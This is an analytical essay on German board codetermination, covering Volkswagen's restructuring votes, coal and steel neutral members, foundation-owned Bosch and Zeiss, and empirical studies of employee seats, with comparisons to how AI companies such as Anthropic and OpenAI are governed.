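| Plants | Zwickau and Emden stay open; car production in Dresden to end in 2025 and in Osnabrück in 2027 |

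Management got large cuts in jobs and capacity without the immediate closures it had threatened. The company negotiated with IG Metall, which could call strikes whether or not it had board seats, so the agreement is weak evidence about the board itself. The seats probably helped, because both sides knew that management would struggle to get a closure through the supervisory board if the talks failed.

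### The plan of 2026

The agreement did not settle matters for long. US tariffs, falling sales in China and cheaper Asian rivals in Europe reduced profits further. By August 2026, the group already planned to cut about 50,000 jobs, mainly through voluntary redundancy, according to DW. In June, sources had disclosed a plan that could double this figure, close four German plants and split off the passenger-car and components businesses, according to a timeline from the exchange operator Euronext (2026).

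The board voted on 9 July. That day, IG Metall held protests at Volkswagen sites across Germany, and the works council gave the chief executive, Oliver Blume, until the next day to explain the plans to staff. In its newspaper, the works council threatened to summon the executives to extraordinary staff meetings if he refused (Volkswagen Betriebsrat, *Ultimatum für Blume*, 2026).

More and Amann's *Volkswagen revamp plan blocked by labour opposition, sources say* reported a vote of 12 to 7 and attributed the result to labour opposition. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The car crisis* also names the government of Lower Saxony. The state had tried to broker a compromise during the meeting, so it was not simply acting for the unions. But the result is consistent with its two members voting with all ten employee representatives.

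Only 19 members could vote because one shareholder seat was vacant. Even with the state's support, the plan would have lost 9 to 10. A vacant shareholder seat has the same effect as an abstention. Volkswagen announced in September that a court had filled the seat (*Marianne Heiß returns to the Supervisory Board*).

Management could still take the plan to the general meeting under section 111 of the Stock Corporation Act, where employees have no vote and three-quarters of the votes cast would be enough. Management considered calling such a meeting as early as October, according to Reuters' *Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?*

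The outcome would have depended on Qatar. If Porsche SE and Qatar had voted for the plan, Lower Saxony had voted against it and nobody else had voted, the plan would have received 77.9%. If every small shareholder had also voted, the plan would have needed just under half of their votes. If all shareholders had voted and Qatar had opposed the plan, Porsche SE and the small shareholders together could have given it only 63%.

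A 77.9% majority is enough under section 111 but not under the Volkswagen Act. Management had a reasonable argument that the Act did not apply, because the Act raises majorities measured by the capital represented, while section 111 counts votes cast. The argument was weaker for splitting off whole businesses, which typically requires more than 80% at Volkswagen. It is also doubtful whether a general meeting could replace the two-thirds board majority needed to move a plant. Reuters expected that using section 111 could lead to a long legal dispute.

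Even an uncertain override can change the negotiations. In the earlier bargaining example, a closure was worth €100 million to shareholders and forcing it through cost €20 million. Suppose a vote at the general meeting has an even chance of success and costs €20 million either way. Without a deal, shareholders would then gain €30 million on average, so they would accept concessions of up to €70 million. That is between the earlier limits of €20 million with a casting vote and €100 million without one.

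### The September compromise

On 3 September 2026 the supervisory board unanimously approved a revised plan that provides for about 50,000 further job cuts worldwide, including management positions. Volkswagen's *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030* also reports that the board acknowledged excess capacity of over 500,000 vehicles in Europe. The company cannot currently promise competitive work for its plants in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm from various dates between 2031 and 2034. It will look for other uses for them and must present a plan for its European plants by the end of June 2027.

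ntv's *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026) judged that the employees had given up a lot and that Blume had won. On the number of jobs this seems right, since management got the additional 50,000 cuts it wanted. Half of the savings may come from Germany, which would mean around 25,000 jobs there, according to Euronext. But the board did not vote to close the four plants, and the company stopped mentioning the plan to split off its main businesses. Management also put the extraordinary shareholder meeting aside, as Amann, Steitz and Dey reported in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*.

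The employees and the state may have made their most lasting concession on procedure, when the board agreed to limit its approval rights to measures that matter to the whole group, with thresholds closer to those of other large German companies. Their 12 votes would then be able to block fewer decisions. The board cannot remove the two-thirds rule for plants, because that rule comes from an Act of parliament.

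### Employee seats or a public shareholder?

Critics often blame employee power for Volkswagen's slow restructuring. Changing one feature of the board at a time shows how much of the slowness employee power explains. The table covers a hypothetical vote in which all employee representatives oppose a closure, the other eight members support it and no seat is vacant.

| Board | Ordinary decision | If the two-thirds rule applies |
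|---|---|---|
| State opposes the closure | Fails 8 to 12 | Fails; 14 votes needed |
| State supports the closure | Ties, then passes 11 to 10 | Fails; 14 votes needed |
| State opposes it, but employees have no seats | Passes 8 to 2 | Passes; 7 votes needed |

Employee representatives cannot block an ordinary decision on their own, as the Thyssenkrupp vote showed, and neither can a public shareholder with two seats, but the two can block it together. The Volkswagen Act gives the employees a second way to block plans that involve building or moving a plant, though it would do little for them if they did not already hold half the seats. The rival explanation attributes Volkswagen's conduct to its public shareholder and special law. These do distinguish the company from Thyssenkrupp, but they depend on codetermination to have this effect.

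Lower Saxony has its own reasons to protect jobs, since five of Volkswagen's six western German assembly plants are in the state and their workers vote in its elections. Politicians from different governing parties have shared this interest. Christian Wulff, a Christian Democratic premier, named secure jobs at the state's plants as a goal. In July 2026 Julia Willie Hamburg, a Green, said that plant closures were no strategy for the future, according to *VW-Aufsichtsrätin*, a news agency report.

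The state's interests still differ from the employees'. Of the four plants without secure work, Emden and Hanover are in Lower Saxony, but Zwickau and Neckarsulm are not. Management could try to win the state over with a plan that spares the two plants in Lower Saxony. If it succeeded and the two-thirds rule did not apply, the vote would be tied and the chair could decide it. The employee side therefore has reason to insist on a solution for all four plants, so that the state does not settle separately.

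Private owners can also disagree. In September 2008, while the sports-car maker Porsche was trying to take control of Volkswagen, the employee side proposed a motion against Porsche. According to a newspaper report reproduced by Schmid and Buhr, it passed because Ferdinand Piëch, who was Volkswagen's chair and a member of one of the families that owned Porsche, abstained. The ten employee votes therefore outnumbered the nine shareholder votes, this time without support from Lower Saxony's representatives.

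A casting vote protects owners only when they agree on what they want. Otherwise the employee side can decide which group of owners wins, even if one group has most of the shareholder votes. In a split like that of 2008, the casting vote does not help the other owners, because the chair has left their side. The same question arises at Anthropic, where founders, trustees and investors may want different things.

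## Coal and steel companies: a neutral member instead of a casting vote

At Volkswagen, Lower Saxony's two board members can decide a dispute between the owning families and the workforce. In coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, that role belongs to a single neutral member whom both sides are supposed to accept.

The neutral member is older than the casting vote. After the war the Allies confiscated the Ruhr steel industry and put the industrialist Heinrich Dinkelbach in charge of breaking it up. In 1947 he proposed boards with five members for each side and a neutral eleventh member to break ties, according to EBSCO's *Bundestag Passes Legislation on Codetermination*, an encyclopedia article. When the companies began to return to their old owners, the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, said that this form of codetermination violated German company law and could not stay.

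The unions then held strike ballots. In steel, 95.8% of those voting were ready to strike, and in mining 92.8%, according to Route Solidarität's *Wer für sein Menschenrecht und seine Freiheit kämpfen will* (2026), a history of the dispute. IG Metall asked steelworkers to resign, effective at the end of January 1951, so that the union would not owe damages if a court found the strike unlawful. On 11 January Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed with Hans Böckler, the head of the DGB, that a settlement for coal and steel would set no precedent for the rest of the economy. Parliament passed the law in April.

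### The eleven seats

The rules are in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951). The standard board has eleven members:

| Seats | Members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shareholder representatives | Shareholders |
| 1 | Further member on the shareholder side | Shareholders |
| 2 | Employees of the company | Works councils |
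| 2 | Employee representatives whom union federations propose | Works councils |
| 1 | Further member on the employee side, whom union federations propose | Works councils |
| 1 | Neutral member | The other ten propose, shareholders elect |

The general meeting formally elects the employee side as well, but it must accept the works councils' choices.

The two further members and the neutral member may not represent or work for a union or an employers' association, and must not have done so in the year before the election. They also may not work in the company, as employee or employer, or have a significant economic interest in it. All eleven members have the same rights and duties, and none has to follow instructions.

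### Choosing the neutral member

The ten other members propose a candidate by a majority of all ten votes, including at least three from each side. Three votes from each side are therefore enough, but five from one side and one from the other are not. Any three members of the same side can block a candidate.

If the ten cannot agree, or the general meeting rejects their candidate, each side sends two members to a conciliation committee. The committee has a month to name three people, and the general meeting must elect one of them unless it has important reasons to refuse all three. The meeting must state its reasons, and the committee can challenge them before the higher regional court. If the court finds the refusal unjustified, the meeting must elect someone from the list. If the court upholds it, the committee names three more people and the same steps follow. After a second justified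 refusal, the meeting chooses the neutral member on its own.

The general meeting also chooses the neutral member alone if the committee submits no names. Since the committee has no tie-break, its two members from the shareholder side could apparently cause this by rejecting every candidate. They would have to attend, because the committee needs only two members to act and the employee side's pair could otherwise draw up the list without them. The employee side therefore negotiates knowing that a lasting deadlock may let the shareholders choose, even though the procedure looks even.

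A neutral member is hard to remove. Only a court can do it, for good cause, and only if at least three board members apply.

### The veto over the labour director

The management board must include a labour director, who is responsible for personnel. The supervisory board cannot appoint or dismiss this director if a majority of the employee-side members vote against it. On an eleven-seat board, three employee-side votes can block an appointment that the other eight members support. Appointing or dismissing any other executive takes only an ordinary majority, and the neutral member can provide the deciding vote. Companies under the 1976 Act also need a labour director, but their employee representatives have no such veto.

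Labour directors are often former union officials (Fulton, *Codetermination in Germany*, 2020). According to EBSCO, they could rarely prevent layoffs when business was bad, but they could often slow them and influence who lost their jobs first. Casual workers were laid off before women with employed husbands, and people supporting a family were laid off last. The veto gave permanent staff a sympathetic executive, partly at the expense of other workers. The DGB wants to extend the veto to all codetermined companies.

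### The same vote on two boards

Coal and steel companies with more than €25 million of nominal capital may have a 21-member board, with ten members on each side and the neutral member. Such a board is easy to compare with a 20-seat board under the 1976 Act. Suppose the shareholder side proposes to close a plant, the employee side opposes it and every member attends.

| How the members vote | 1976 board, 20 seats | 1951 board, 21 seats |
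|---|---|---|
| Both sides united, neutral member in favour | Two ties, then passes 11 to 10 | Passes 11 to 10 |
| Both sides united, neutral member against | Two ties, then passes 11 to 10 | Fails 10 to 11 |
| Both sides united, neutral member abstains | Two ties, then passes 11 to 10 | Ties 10 to 10 and fails |
| One shareholder member crosses over, neutral member in favour | Fails 9 to 11 | Fails 10 to 11 |
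| One employee member crosses over, neutral member against | Passes 11 to 9 | Passes 11 to 10 |

When both sides are united, the chair decides on the 1976 board and the neutral member on the 1951 board.

In the earlier notation, *j* shareholder members and *x* employee members vote with the other side, while *k* shareholder members and *y* employee members abstain. If the neutral member supports a motion from the shareholder side, it passes whenever 2*x* + *y* ≥ 2*j* + *k*, as under the casting vote. If the neutral member opposes it, it passes only when 2*x* + *y* ≥ 2*j* + *k* + 2. A united shareholder side then has to win over one employee member or persuade two to abstain.

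A neutral member can also give the employee side a majority, which a chair loyal to the shareholders would not do. Suppose the employee representatives propose requiring the board's consent for all plant closures. On a 1976 board, the motion fails if the shareholder side is united, but on a 1951 board, the neutral member can vote with the employees and pass it 11 to 10.

The neutral member's expected vote also changes what the two sides will settle for, just as an uncertain vote at the general meeting would. Take the earlier closure, worth *V* = €100 million to the shareholders, and suppose that forcing a vote costs them *F* = €20 million whether they win or lose. If the neutral member will support the closure with probability *p*, the shareholders can expect *pV* − *F* without a deal. They will therefore accept concessions of up to (1 − *p*)*V* + *F*, as long as forcing a vote is worthwhile.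 That limit is €20 million if support is certain and €40 million if its probability is 80%. Choosing the neutral member therefore partly settles many later disputes in advance, which explains why the law needs such an elaborate procedure for one seat.

However, a vote against the shareholders may not be final. The Stock Corporation Act still applies where it does not contradict the 1951 Act, so management could presumably take a rejected transaction to the general meeting, as Volkswagen's management considered doing.

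### How neutral members have behaved

There is little evidence on how neutral members have voted. One of the few first-hand accounts is a 1975 interview in the magazine *Der Spiegel* with Hans Birnbaum, the chief executive of the steel group Salzgitter, reprinted in *Mehr Demokratie in der Wirtschaft* (Lauschke 2006). In 14 years on the management board, Birnbaum had seen only three decisions made by a bare majority. In every other case, the two sides reached a compromise with management's help and voted unanimously. These years included restructurings that eliminated many jobs, which Birnbaum thought would have been much harder if the works councils had not shared the responsibility.

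Three close votes in 14 years suggest that neutral members, like chairs with a casting vote, matter mostly because both sides know what will happen if they fail to agree. But Birnbaum was arguing publicly for the coal and steel model, and he did not say how the neutral member voted in those three cases. Salzgitter may also have been unusually harmonious. Birnbaum said he would not advise his worst enemy to become chief executive against the employees' votes, and he often sat with the head of the group works council until late in the evening.

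Dorothea Brinkmann-Herz, who interviewed members of coal and steel boards for a book in 1972, gave a less favourable account. She had hoped to prove that this kind of codetermination was useful. Instead she concluded that the boards neither balanced the two sides' aims nor controlled management, because nearly all the activity she found came from individual members rather than from a whole side or the whole board.

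A review of the book, *Zur Eignung des Aufsichtsrats als Organ der Mitbestimmung im Unternehmen*, doubted that interviews could support this conclusion. Board members might not remember who had influenced a decision, or might slant their answers because codetermination was a political issue. The reviewer also argued that a spokesperson who negotiates alone may still have the group's backing. That objection seems right, and Birnbaum's evenings with the works council show how much can happen outside formal meetings. If the important talks happen informally, a neutral member who is not part of them will mostly vote on compromises that others have already reached.

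EBSCO goes further, claiming that the nominally neutral chair generally represented the owners. It offers no evidence and may be confusing the neutral member with the chair, since the 1951 Act does not require them to be the same person. Still, the claim is not absurd, because the shareholders ultimately choose the neutral member if the two sides never agree on one.

Few companies still work this way. Fulton estimated in 2020 that the law covered "probably only around 30" companies. The coal and steel industries have shrunk, and a company that moves into another business stops being covered once it has gone six consecutive years without meeting the law's criteria.

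### Why parliament chose differently in 1976

Adenauer's understanding with Böckler had limited the model to coal and steel, but the unions had always meant to extend it. In 1965 the DGB called for boards with a neutral member in all large companies. The Social Democrats (SPD) later proposed much the same, but they governed in coalition with the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and could not pass a law without them.

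The FDP agreed that a board with two equal sides needed a third element to resolve a deadlock. In a radio debate in July 1973, which Lauschke also reprints, the FDP minister Werner Maihofer rejected a "neutral eleventh man" for this role. He wanted to give the deciding votes to executive staff, who would have separate seats. They knew the business from the inside and would bring the interest of the company as a whole to the board.

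Friedhelm Farthmann of the SPD conceded that making one neutral person the umpire was problematic, and was willing to replace that person with a neutral group. But he objected that executive staff were either employees or part of the management that the board was supposed to control. By his count, 110,000 employees at Daimler-Benz would have had four seats and 1,800 executives would have had two. Norbert Blüm, from the employee wing of the opposition Christian Democrats, doubted that people hoping for promotion were the best choice to supervise those above them.

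The coalition's bill therefore had two equal sides and no neutral member, and let the general meeting decide deadlocks. Birnbaum thought this would take too long in a company with thousands of shareholders, and wanted the board to resolve ties itself. The final Act made this possible by giving the chair a second vote. The executive staff got one seat, but it was on the employee side, so they could not act as an independent third group.

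Constitutional doubts also helped shift the law in the shareholders' favour. In December 1975 Philipp von Bismarck, who chaired the Christian Democrats' economic council, said the opposition had shown that essential parts of the bill were unconstitutional and had forced the coalition to amend it. A neutral member would have been even harder to defend constitutionally, because shareholders would have lost the final say in ordinary board decisions.

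### A model for independent trustees?

If each side votes as a bloc, a casting vote settles in advance which side wins. A company that creates seats for independent trustees usually wants a board on which investors cannot count on winning. A neutral member suits that aim better than a German chair does, and the 1951 Act shows how to write the role into enforceable rules. The Act excludes people with a financial stake or recent ties to either side, and it protects the neutral member from dismissal by those who lose a vote. The selection process also gives both sides a reason to respect the result, which is harder to achieve if trustees choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do.

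But the procedure requires two organised sides. In the steel industry, works councils and union federations can nominate people, reject a candidate and negotiate over a replacement. An AI company may have investors, founders and staff, but the people a trustee is meant to protect often have no organisation that could do this. If only investors and founders had to agree on the neutral member, they would probably find someone acceptable to both, and the public would have no say.

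The prospect of reappointment can also weaken a neutral member's independence. A member who wants another term needs support from both sides again, and three opponents on either side of an eleven-seat board can block the proposal. The member may therefore find it safer to vote with each side in turn, or to press for a compromise whatever the merits. There is also more reason to keep the shareholders' support, because they may still be able to elect a member the employee side rejects at the end of the conciliation procedure, while a member the shareholders reject has no similar way to be reappointed. A single long term without reappointment would remove most of this problem, although members may still care about their next job elsewhere.

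The most serious objection is that the 1951 Act gives the neutral member a vote but no separate goal to defend. That is reasonable for someone who settles disputes between capital and labour, but the vote has little effect when the two sides agree. If owners and employees both profit from a plant that pollutes the neighbourhood, the neutral member can object and lose 10 to 1. Employee representatives have not reliably spoken for outsiders either. According to EBSCO, they almost always put their own company's workers ahead of working people in general. Investors and staff at an AI company could also both gain from releasing a risky product early. Trustees meant to prevent that need enough votes to outvote everyone else on the board.

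## Bosch and Zeiss: employee seats in companies owned by foundations

Trustees already have enough votes to outvote everyone else at two large German companies, Bosch and Zeiss. Bosch makes car parts, power tools and household appliances, and Zeiss makes optical and precision instruments. Foundations own nearly all of Bosch and all of Zeiss, and the people who control the two companies have almost no personal claim on the profits. Employees still elect half of each supervisory board, and the chair has a casting vote. These are the German companies most similar to Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to OpenAI, where a foundation appoints the board.

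### How Bosch separates money from votes

Robert Bosch founded the company in 1886 and died in 1942, leaving a will that outlined three possible ownership structures. The executors chose the present one, which dates from 1964, according to stewards.gr's *Bosch*, a profile by advocates of this kind of ownership. The current percentages come from Bosch (2026), except for the family's share of the capital:

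| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation | 94% | None |
| ERBO II, a non-profit company founded by the family | 5% | None |
| Bosch itself | 1% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a trust company | 0.01% | 93% |
| The founder's descendants | 0.001% | 7% |

The descendants used to own about 7.4% of the capital. In December 2020 the family announced that it would transfer almost all of this stake to two non-profit bodies while keeping its votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020).

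The foundation receives most of the dividends and spends them on charitable work, but it has transferred its votes to the trust. The trust's partners therefore control the company, and the foundation has no influence on its strategy. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* defends this with a 1972 remark by Hans L. Merkle, who ran Bosch at the time, that the foundation could work "for the common good without thereby questioning the company's own business practices". The trust's task is to secure the company's long-term existence and financial independence.

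### Who sits in the trust

At the beginning of 2026, the trust had ten partners, including the majority owner of the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail, a spokesperson for the Bosch family, and two sitting Bosch executives: Stefan Hartung, the chief executive, and his deputy, Christian Fischer. Describing the trust as a body of former executives and outsiders is therefore slightly wrong.

According to stewards.gr, partners cannot sell their voting shares or leave them to their heirs. They pass them to the next generation of partners. Bosch announces new partners without stating who elected them. The sitting partners presumably choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

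Partners can also leave early. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the retail group that owns Lidl, joined in April 2025 and left after a year because his group's business increasingly overlapped with Bosch's. According to Bosch, Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the mail-order group Otto, replaced him. Hartung resigned from the company and the trust at the end of June 2026, and Bosch named Fischer chief executive.

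Bosch keeps its management board and supervisory board separate, as German law requires, but its chief executive has been a partner in the body that elects half of the supervisory board. Two executives among ten partners cannot decide much alone, but a trust meant to hold managers to a mission would be more independent without executives as partners.

### What the casting vote protects at Bosch

The 1976 Act applies to Bosch even though its owner is charitable. Bosch's supervisory board has 20 members. Judging by the job titles on the list Bosch published before the 2026 changes, ten belong to the employee side, including three IG Metall officials and a representative of the executive staff.

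Six of the ten shareholder members on that list were also partners in the trust, the minimum needed to elect the chair in the second ballot. The chair, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, is also the trust's managing partner, and his predecessor held both positions. One of the other shareholder members was a trustee of the charity.

Nobody on this board represents an investor seeking personal gain. Nearly all of its seats are non-owner seats under the definition used for AI companies, because the trust that fills the shareholder side holds only a token share of the capital. The chair's casting vote therefore keeps control with the trust's partners.

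That makes it harder to defend the casting vote by the usual argument that shareholders bear the losses. At Bosch, the loss from a failing plant would fall mainly on the projects the foundation supports, and neither the foundation nor these projects have a vote. The partners can claim to protect the foundation's income, but they do so as its agents, much as a neutral member might.

The trust would also keep most of its power without the casting vote. It holds 93% of the shareholder votes, so it could approve a transaction alone even if the supervisory board had vetoed it, whereas Volkswagen's largest owner would have needed Qatar's support. Bosch is a GmbH, a private limited company whose shareholders can generally give its managers instructions. The casting vote therefore matters most for appointing managers, which remains the supervisory board's job.

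### Zeiss and its statute

The physicist and entrepreneur Ernst Abbe set up the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in 1889. It has been the sole owner of Zeiss since 1891 and of the glassmaker Schott since 1919. Unlike Bosch's foundation, it also controls the votes, under a statute available in German and English (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024).

The statute gives the foundation two purposes: to continue the two companies and to promote science and other public interests. Because the first purpose is not charitable, the foundation does not qualify for the tax status of a non-profit, as Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung explains on its website. The rules that follow from these purposes are unusually specific:

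- The foundation may not sell its shares or let outside investors in. The main exception is a threat to a company's existence, and even then all the members of the foundation's two governing bodies must agree.
- A company pays the foundation nothing if its equity is 20% or less of its total assets. The permitted range then rises in steps, up to between 5% and 14% of annual profit for companies with equity above 40%.
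- The companies must take exemplary social responsibility for their staff, and the normal working day may not exceed eight hours unless a collective or works agreement provides otherwise.

If a company with an equity ratio of 45% earns €1 billion, the foundation may take between €50 million and €140 million, so at least €860 million stays in the company.

The science ministers of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia form the Carl Zeiss Foundation's administration. They appoint the three members of the shareholder council, who must have experience of managing or supervising international companies. A science association and the chambers of commerce each propose one of the three, and the ministers can refuse a proposal only for an important reason. Members serve for five years, and the ministers can dismiss them early only for an important reason.

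The council, rather than the ministers, votes the foundation's shares and elects the shareholder side of both companies' supervisory boards, although the ministers can reject a candidate for an important reason. The ministers are therefore less directly involved in decisions on plant closures than Lower Saxony's premier, who personally votes on them at Volkswagen.

The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's statute leaves the number of employee board seats to German codetermination law, which gives employees half the seats in companies of this size. The chair of the foundation's council must sit on the supervisory boards of both its companies and should also chair them. The other two council members may not sit on either board. The foundation's *Foundation Administration* lists Michael Bolle as chair of both. If shareholder and employee representatives tie, the casting vote therefore normally goes to someone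 whom two ministers appointed to look after a company that nobody can personally own.

The foundation has also had to provide for ties among its own controllers. Both ministers must agree on a decision, and until 2024 the statute had no procedure for a lasting disagreement. Now either minister can ask the council for a recommendation, after which the two vote again. If they still disagree, either can ask the council to decide. The procedure excludes amendments to the statute but covers appointments to the council, so the council's remaining members may end up choosing a colleague.

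Employees have no seats in the Carl Zeiss Foundation's governing bodies, but they can defend its rules in court. The ministers may change the statute only if circumstances make a provision impossible, impracticable or clearly contrary to the founder's intentions. Any employee of Zeiss or Schott can challenge a change within twelve months, as can executives and the founder's descendants in Germany down to the third generation. Nobody may change the foundation's purposes or this right to sue.

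The Zeiss rule gives the right to sue to thousands of people who have a reason to watch the owner and whom the owner did not select. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, by comparison, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the company's duties. The Zeiss rule covers changes to the statute but not ordinary business decisions, so an employee could not use it to stop a plant closure.

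### Bosch cuts jobs

The car industry's troubles tested whether a company without profit-seeking owners would treat its workforce differently. At Bosch's 2025 press conference, managers said that jobs would be lost, particularly in Germany and Europe, and that they had been discussing earlier cuts with employee representatives for some time (Bosch's *Forging ahead with ambition and determination*). In September 2025, management announced about 13,000 further job cuts by 2030, mostly at the German sites of its car-parts business, Mobility.

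Hartung and Forschner (2026) told reporters in *Developing forward* that by April 2026 management had reached agreements with employee representatives at every affected German Mobility site. Hartung said Bosch had spent a lot of money on the agreements, partly out of fairness to the people affected, but that further delay would have cost significantly more. This fits the earlier bargaining model, in which costly delay gives management a reason to pay for agreement.

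No casting vote on these cuts has become public, and the site agreements probably reduced the need for one. Several employee representatives on the supervisory board also lead works councils.

The results for 2025 show what the cuts cost and what management chose to protect:

| Item | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restructuring expenses | €2.7 billion |
| Result after tax | Loss of €0.4 billion, after a profit of €1.3 billion in 2024 |
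| Capital expenditure | €4.1 billion |
| Research and development | €7.9 billion |
| Reduction in staff, adjusted for acquisitions and similar changes | About 15,000 |

Bosch kept investing heavily in a year when it lost money, as supporters of foundation ownership would expect. It also cut thousands of jobs and kept its target of a 7% profit margin. A company that will not sell voting control to outsiders must fund its plans mainly from earnings or loans. The trust's duty to protect financial independence therefore gives the partners a reason to want high profits, even though they receive almost none of them. Owners seeking profit for themselves might have cut more jobs or offered less in return, but we can't tell from one company.

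The terms varied by site. In September 2026 Bosch announced that it would cut 900 of 1,800 jobs in Nuremberg by 2029, according to dpa-AFX's *Bosch halbiert seine Belegschaft in Nürnberg* (2026). Evertiq's *Bosch to cut 900 jobs at Nuremberg plant* (2026) reported that IG Metall warned the plant might close after that. In Bamberg, an October agreement ruled out dismissals until the end of 2032 and kept a 32-hour week, according to Dobler's *Bosch sichert das Werk Bamberg bis 2032, die 32-Stunden-Woche bleibt* (2026). Mario Gutmann, the head of the Bamberg works council, was publicly listed as a supervisory board member. His seat may have helped Bamberg get better terms, but no public evidence links the two.

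In October 2026 management also announced that it would move Mobility, IT, real estate and internal services into subsidiaries. About 62,500 people will change employer, and Fischer promised to leave their contracts unchanged, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bosch-Chef* (2026). Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Bosch-Betriebsratschef richtet Appell an betroffene Mitarbeiter* reported that in early November it was still unclear whether collective wage agreements would cover the new companies.

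Employees should keep their seats on the parent's board after the move, because the staff of subsidiaries are counted too. Large subsidiaries will also need parity boards of their own. But under section 32, only the shareholder members of Bosch's board will decide how Bosch votes when those subsidiaries elect their shareholder representatives. More decisions about Mobility may then move to a board whose shareholder members were chosen by the trust's representatives.

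### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

In theory, foundation ownership has weaknesses. People who control a company but do not share in its profits may pay less attention to costs. They may also turn down outside capital to avoid diluting their control, and no buyer can take over the company to replace poor managers.

Much of the evidence on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control large companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. A 2018 study by the economist Steen Thomsen and several coauthors found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse financially than other listed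 Danish companies. In the lecture slides *Steward Ownership*, Sanders summarises the Danish studies as showing long-term economic success and strong staff loyalty.

These findings are evidence against the prediction that such companies must decline without profit-seeking owners. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the success, because founders choose which companies to give away. Bosch, for example, was already 78 years old when its present structure began.

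Selection alone could make foundation-owned companies appear far more durable. Suppose 60% of healthy companies and 10% of weak ones survive the next 40 years, whoever owns them. If foundations receive only healthy companies, and half of all other companies are weak, 60% of foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with 35% of the others. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of similar age, size and industry, but a founder may know things about a company's prospects that its accounts do not show.

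For AI developers, the choice of outcomes to measure is a bigger problem than the choice of companies to study. *Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) describes profit in foundation-owned companies as a means to the organisation's purpose. At Bosch and Zeiss, that purpose includes keeping the company going, so survival is a fair measure of success. A foundation that is supposed to make an AI developer safe might have to delay a product, give up revenue or even let a competitor overtake the company. Judged by survival, investment and profits, those decisions would be classed as failures, and a company that abandoned its mission to stay in business would be classed as a success.

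Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes*, warn against blind trust in these structures because people can also use them for quite different ends. Better evidence would come from decisions in which the mission and the company's commercial interest clearly conflicted. Bosch's job cuts are a poor test because the trust's mission and the company's need to save money both favored them.

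## What studies of employee board seats have measured

Employee board seats are easier to study than foundation ownership, at least in small companies, because a 1994 German law made the seats depend on the date a company was registered. Founders choose which companies to give to foundations, so it is hard to tell whether foundation ownership makes companies last longer.

### A cut-off date in August 1994

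Before August 1994, most German stock corporations had to give employees a third of their supervisory board seats, however few people they employed. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees. The opposition, which had a majority in the upper chamber of parliament, wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they compromised. Existing stock corporations kept their employee seats, while those registered from 10 August onwards needed them only if they grew past 500 employees.

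*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. Such companies should be similar in most respects other than their boards. The law did change the boards. Among small listed companies, employees held 29.9% of the seats in the older group and 3.0% in the newer one.

Older companies might still pay differently simply because they are older. The economists therefore also looked at private limited companies (GmbHs) of the same ages, whose rules did not change in 1994:

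effect of the seats = (older − newer stock corporations) − (older − newer GmbHs)

If age alone raised wages by 1%, it should do so in both types of company, so the subtraction would remove that effect. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

Owners could have spoiled the comparison by delaying registration until after 10 August, but they had little warning, and Jäger and colleagues found no jump in new stock corporations after that date. An older company also could not remove its employee seats by registering again.

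The study used social security records for wages and company accounts for most other outcomes. It covered West German companies with at least ten full-time employees.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of one-third employee seats | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Company's pay premium | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Not clearly different from zero; the more precise estimates rule out more than 4% |
| Employees' share of value added | About 3 percentage points lower in most versions | Not clearly different from zero |
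| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Not clearly different from zero |
| Fixed assets per worker | 56% to 80% higher | Statistically significant at the 5% or 10% level, but very imprecise |
| Profitability | No effect found | No data on dividends or market value |

The pay premium is the part of wages that depends on the employer rather than the worker's characteristics. American unions, by comparison, raise wages by an estimated 10% to 20%. Employee seats also did not narrow pay differences within companies or give workers a larger share of any extra output. With or without the seats, a company with 10% more value added per worker paid only about 0.7% more.

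Jäger and colleagues found that firms with employee seats had more capital per worker, although their estimates are compatible with anything from almost no difference to more than twice as much. Many economists had expected employee seats to reduce investment through what they call hold-up. Once owners have paid for a factory, they cannot easily get the money back, so employees with more power can demand a larger share of its earnings, and owners who expect this build less.

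More capital does not always benefit shareholders. Managers may keep money in the company that they should pay out, because they enjoy running a larger one. The study lacked the dividend data to test this properly.

The study's main limitation for large companies is that fewer than 7% of the newer stock corporations had reached 500 employees. Employees in the older ones held only a third of the seats, so a united shareholder side would win 8 to 4 on a 12-member board without a casting vote. The study therefore measures what employees gain from board seats when they have too few to force a tie.

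### Finland, Norway and France

A 1991 Finnish law gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on either the board or an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared companies above and below that threshold. Labour productivity rose in the companies the law covered. Their employees were no less likely to quit, but fewer left involuntarily.

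In their overview in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) add that wages rose slightly. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their employees, which usually gives employees fairly soft influence. An earlier version of *Voice at Work* also reported interviews and surveys, which suggested that representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information.

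The Finnish study covers a recession, which may have affected larger and smaller companies differently. It also cannot isolate the effect of a board seat with a vote, because the law allowed advisory councils.

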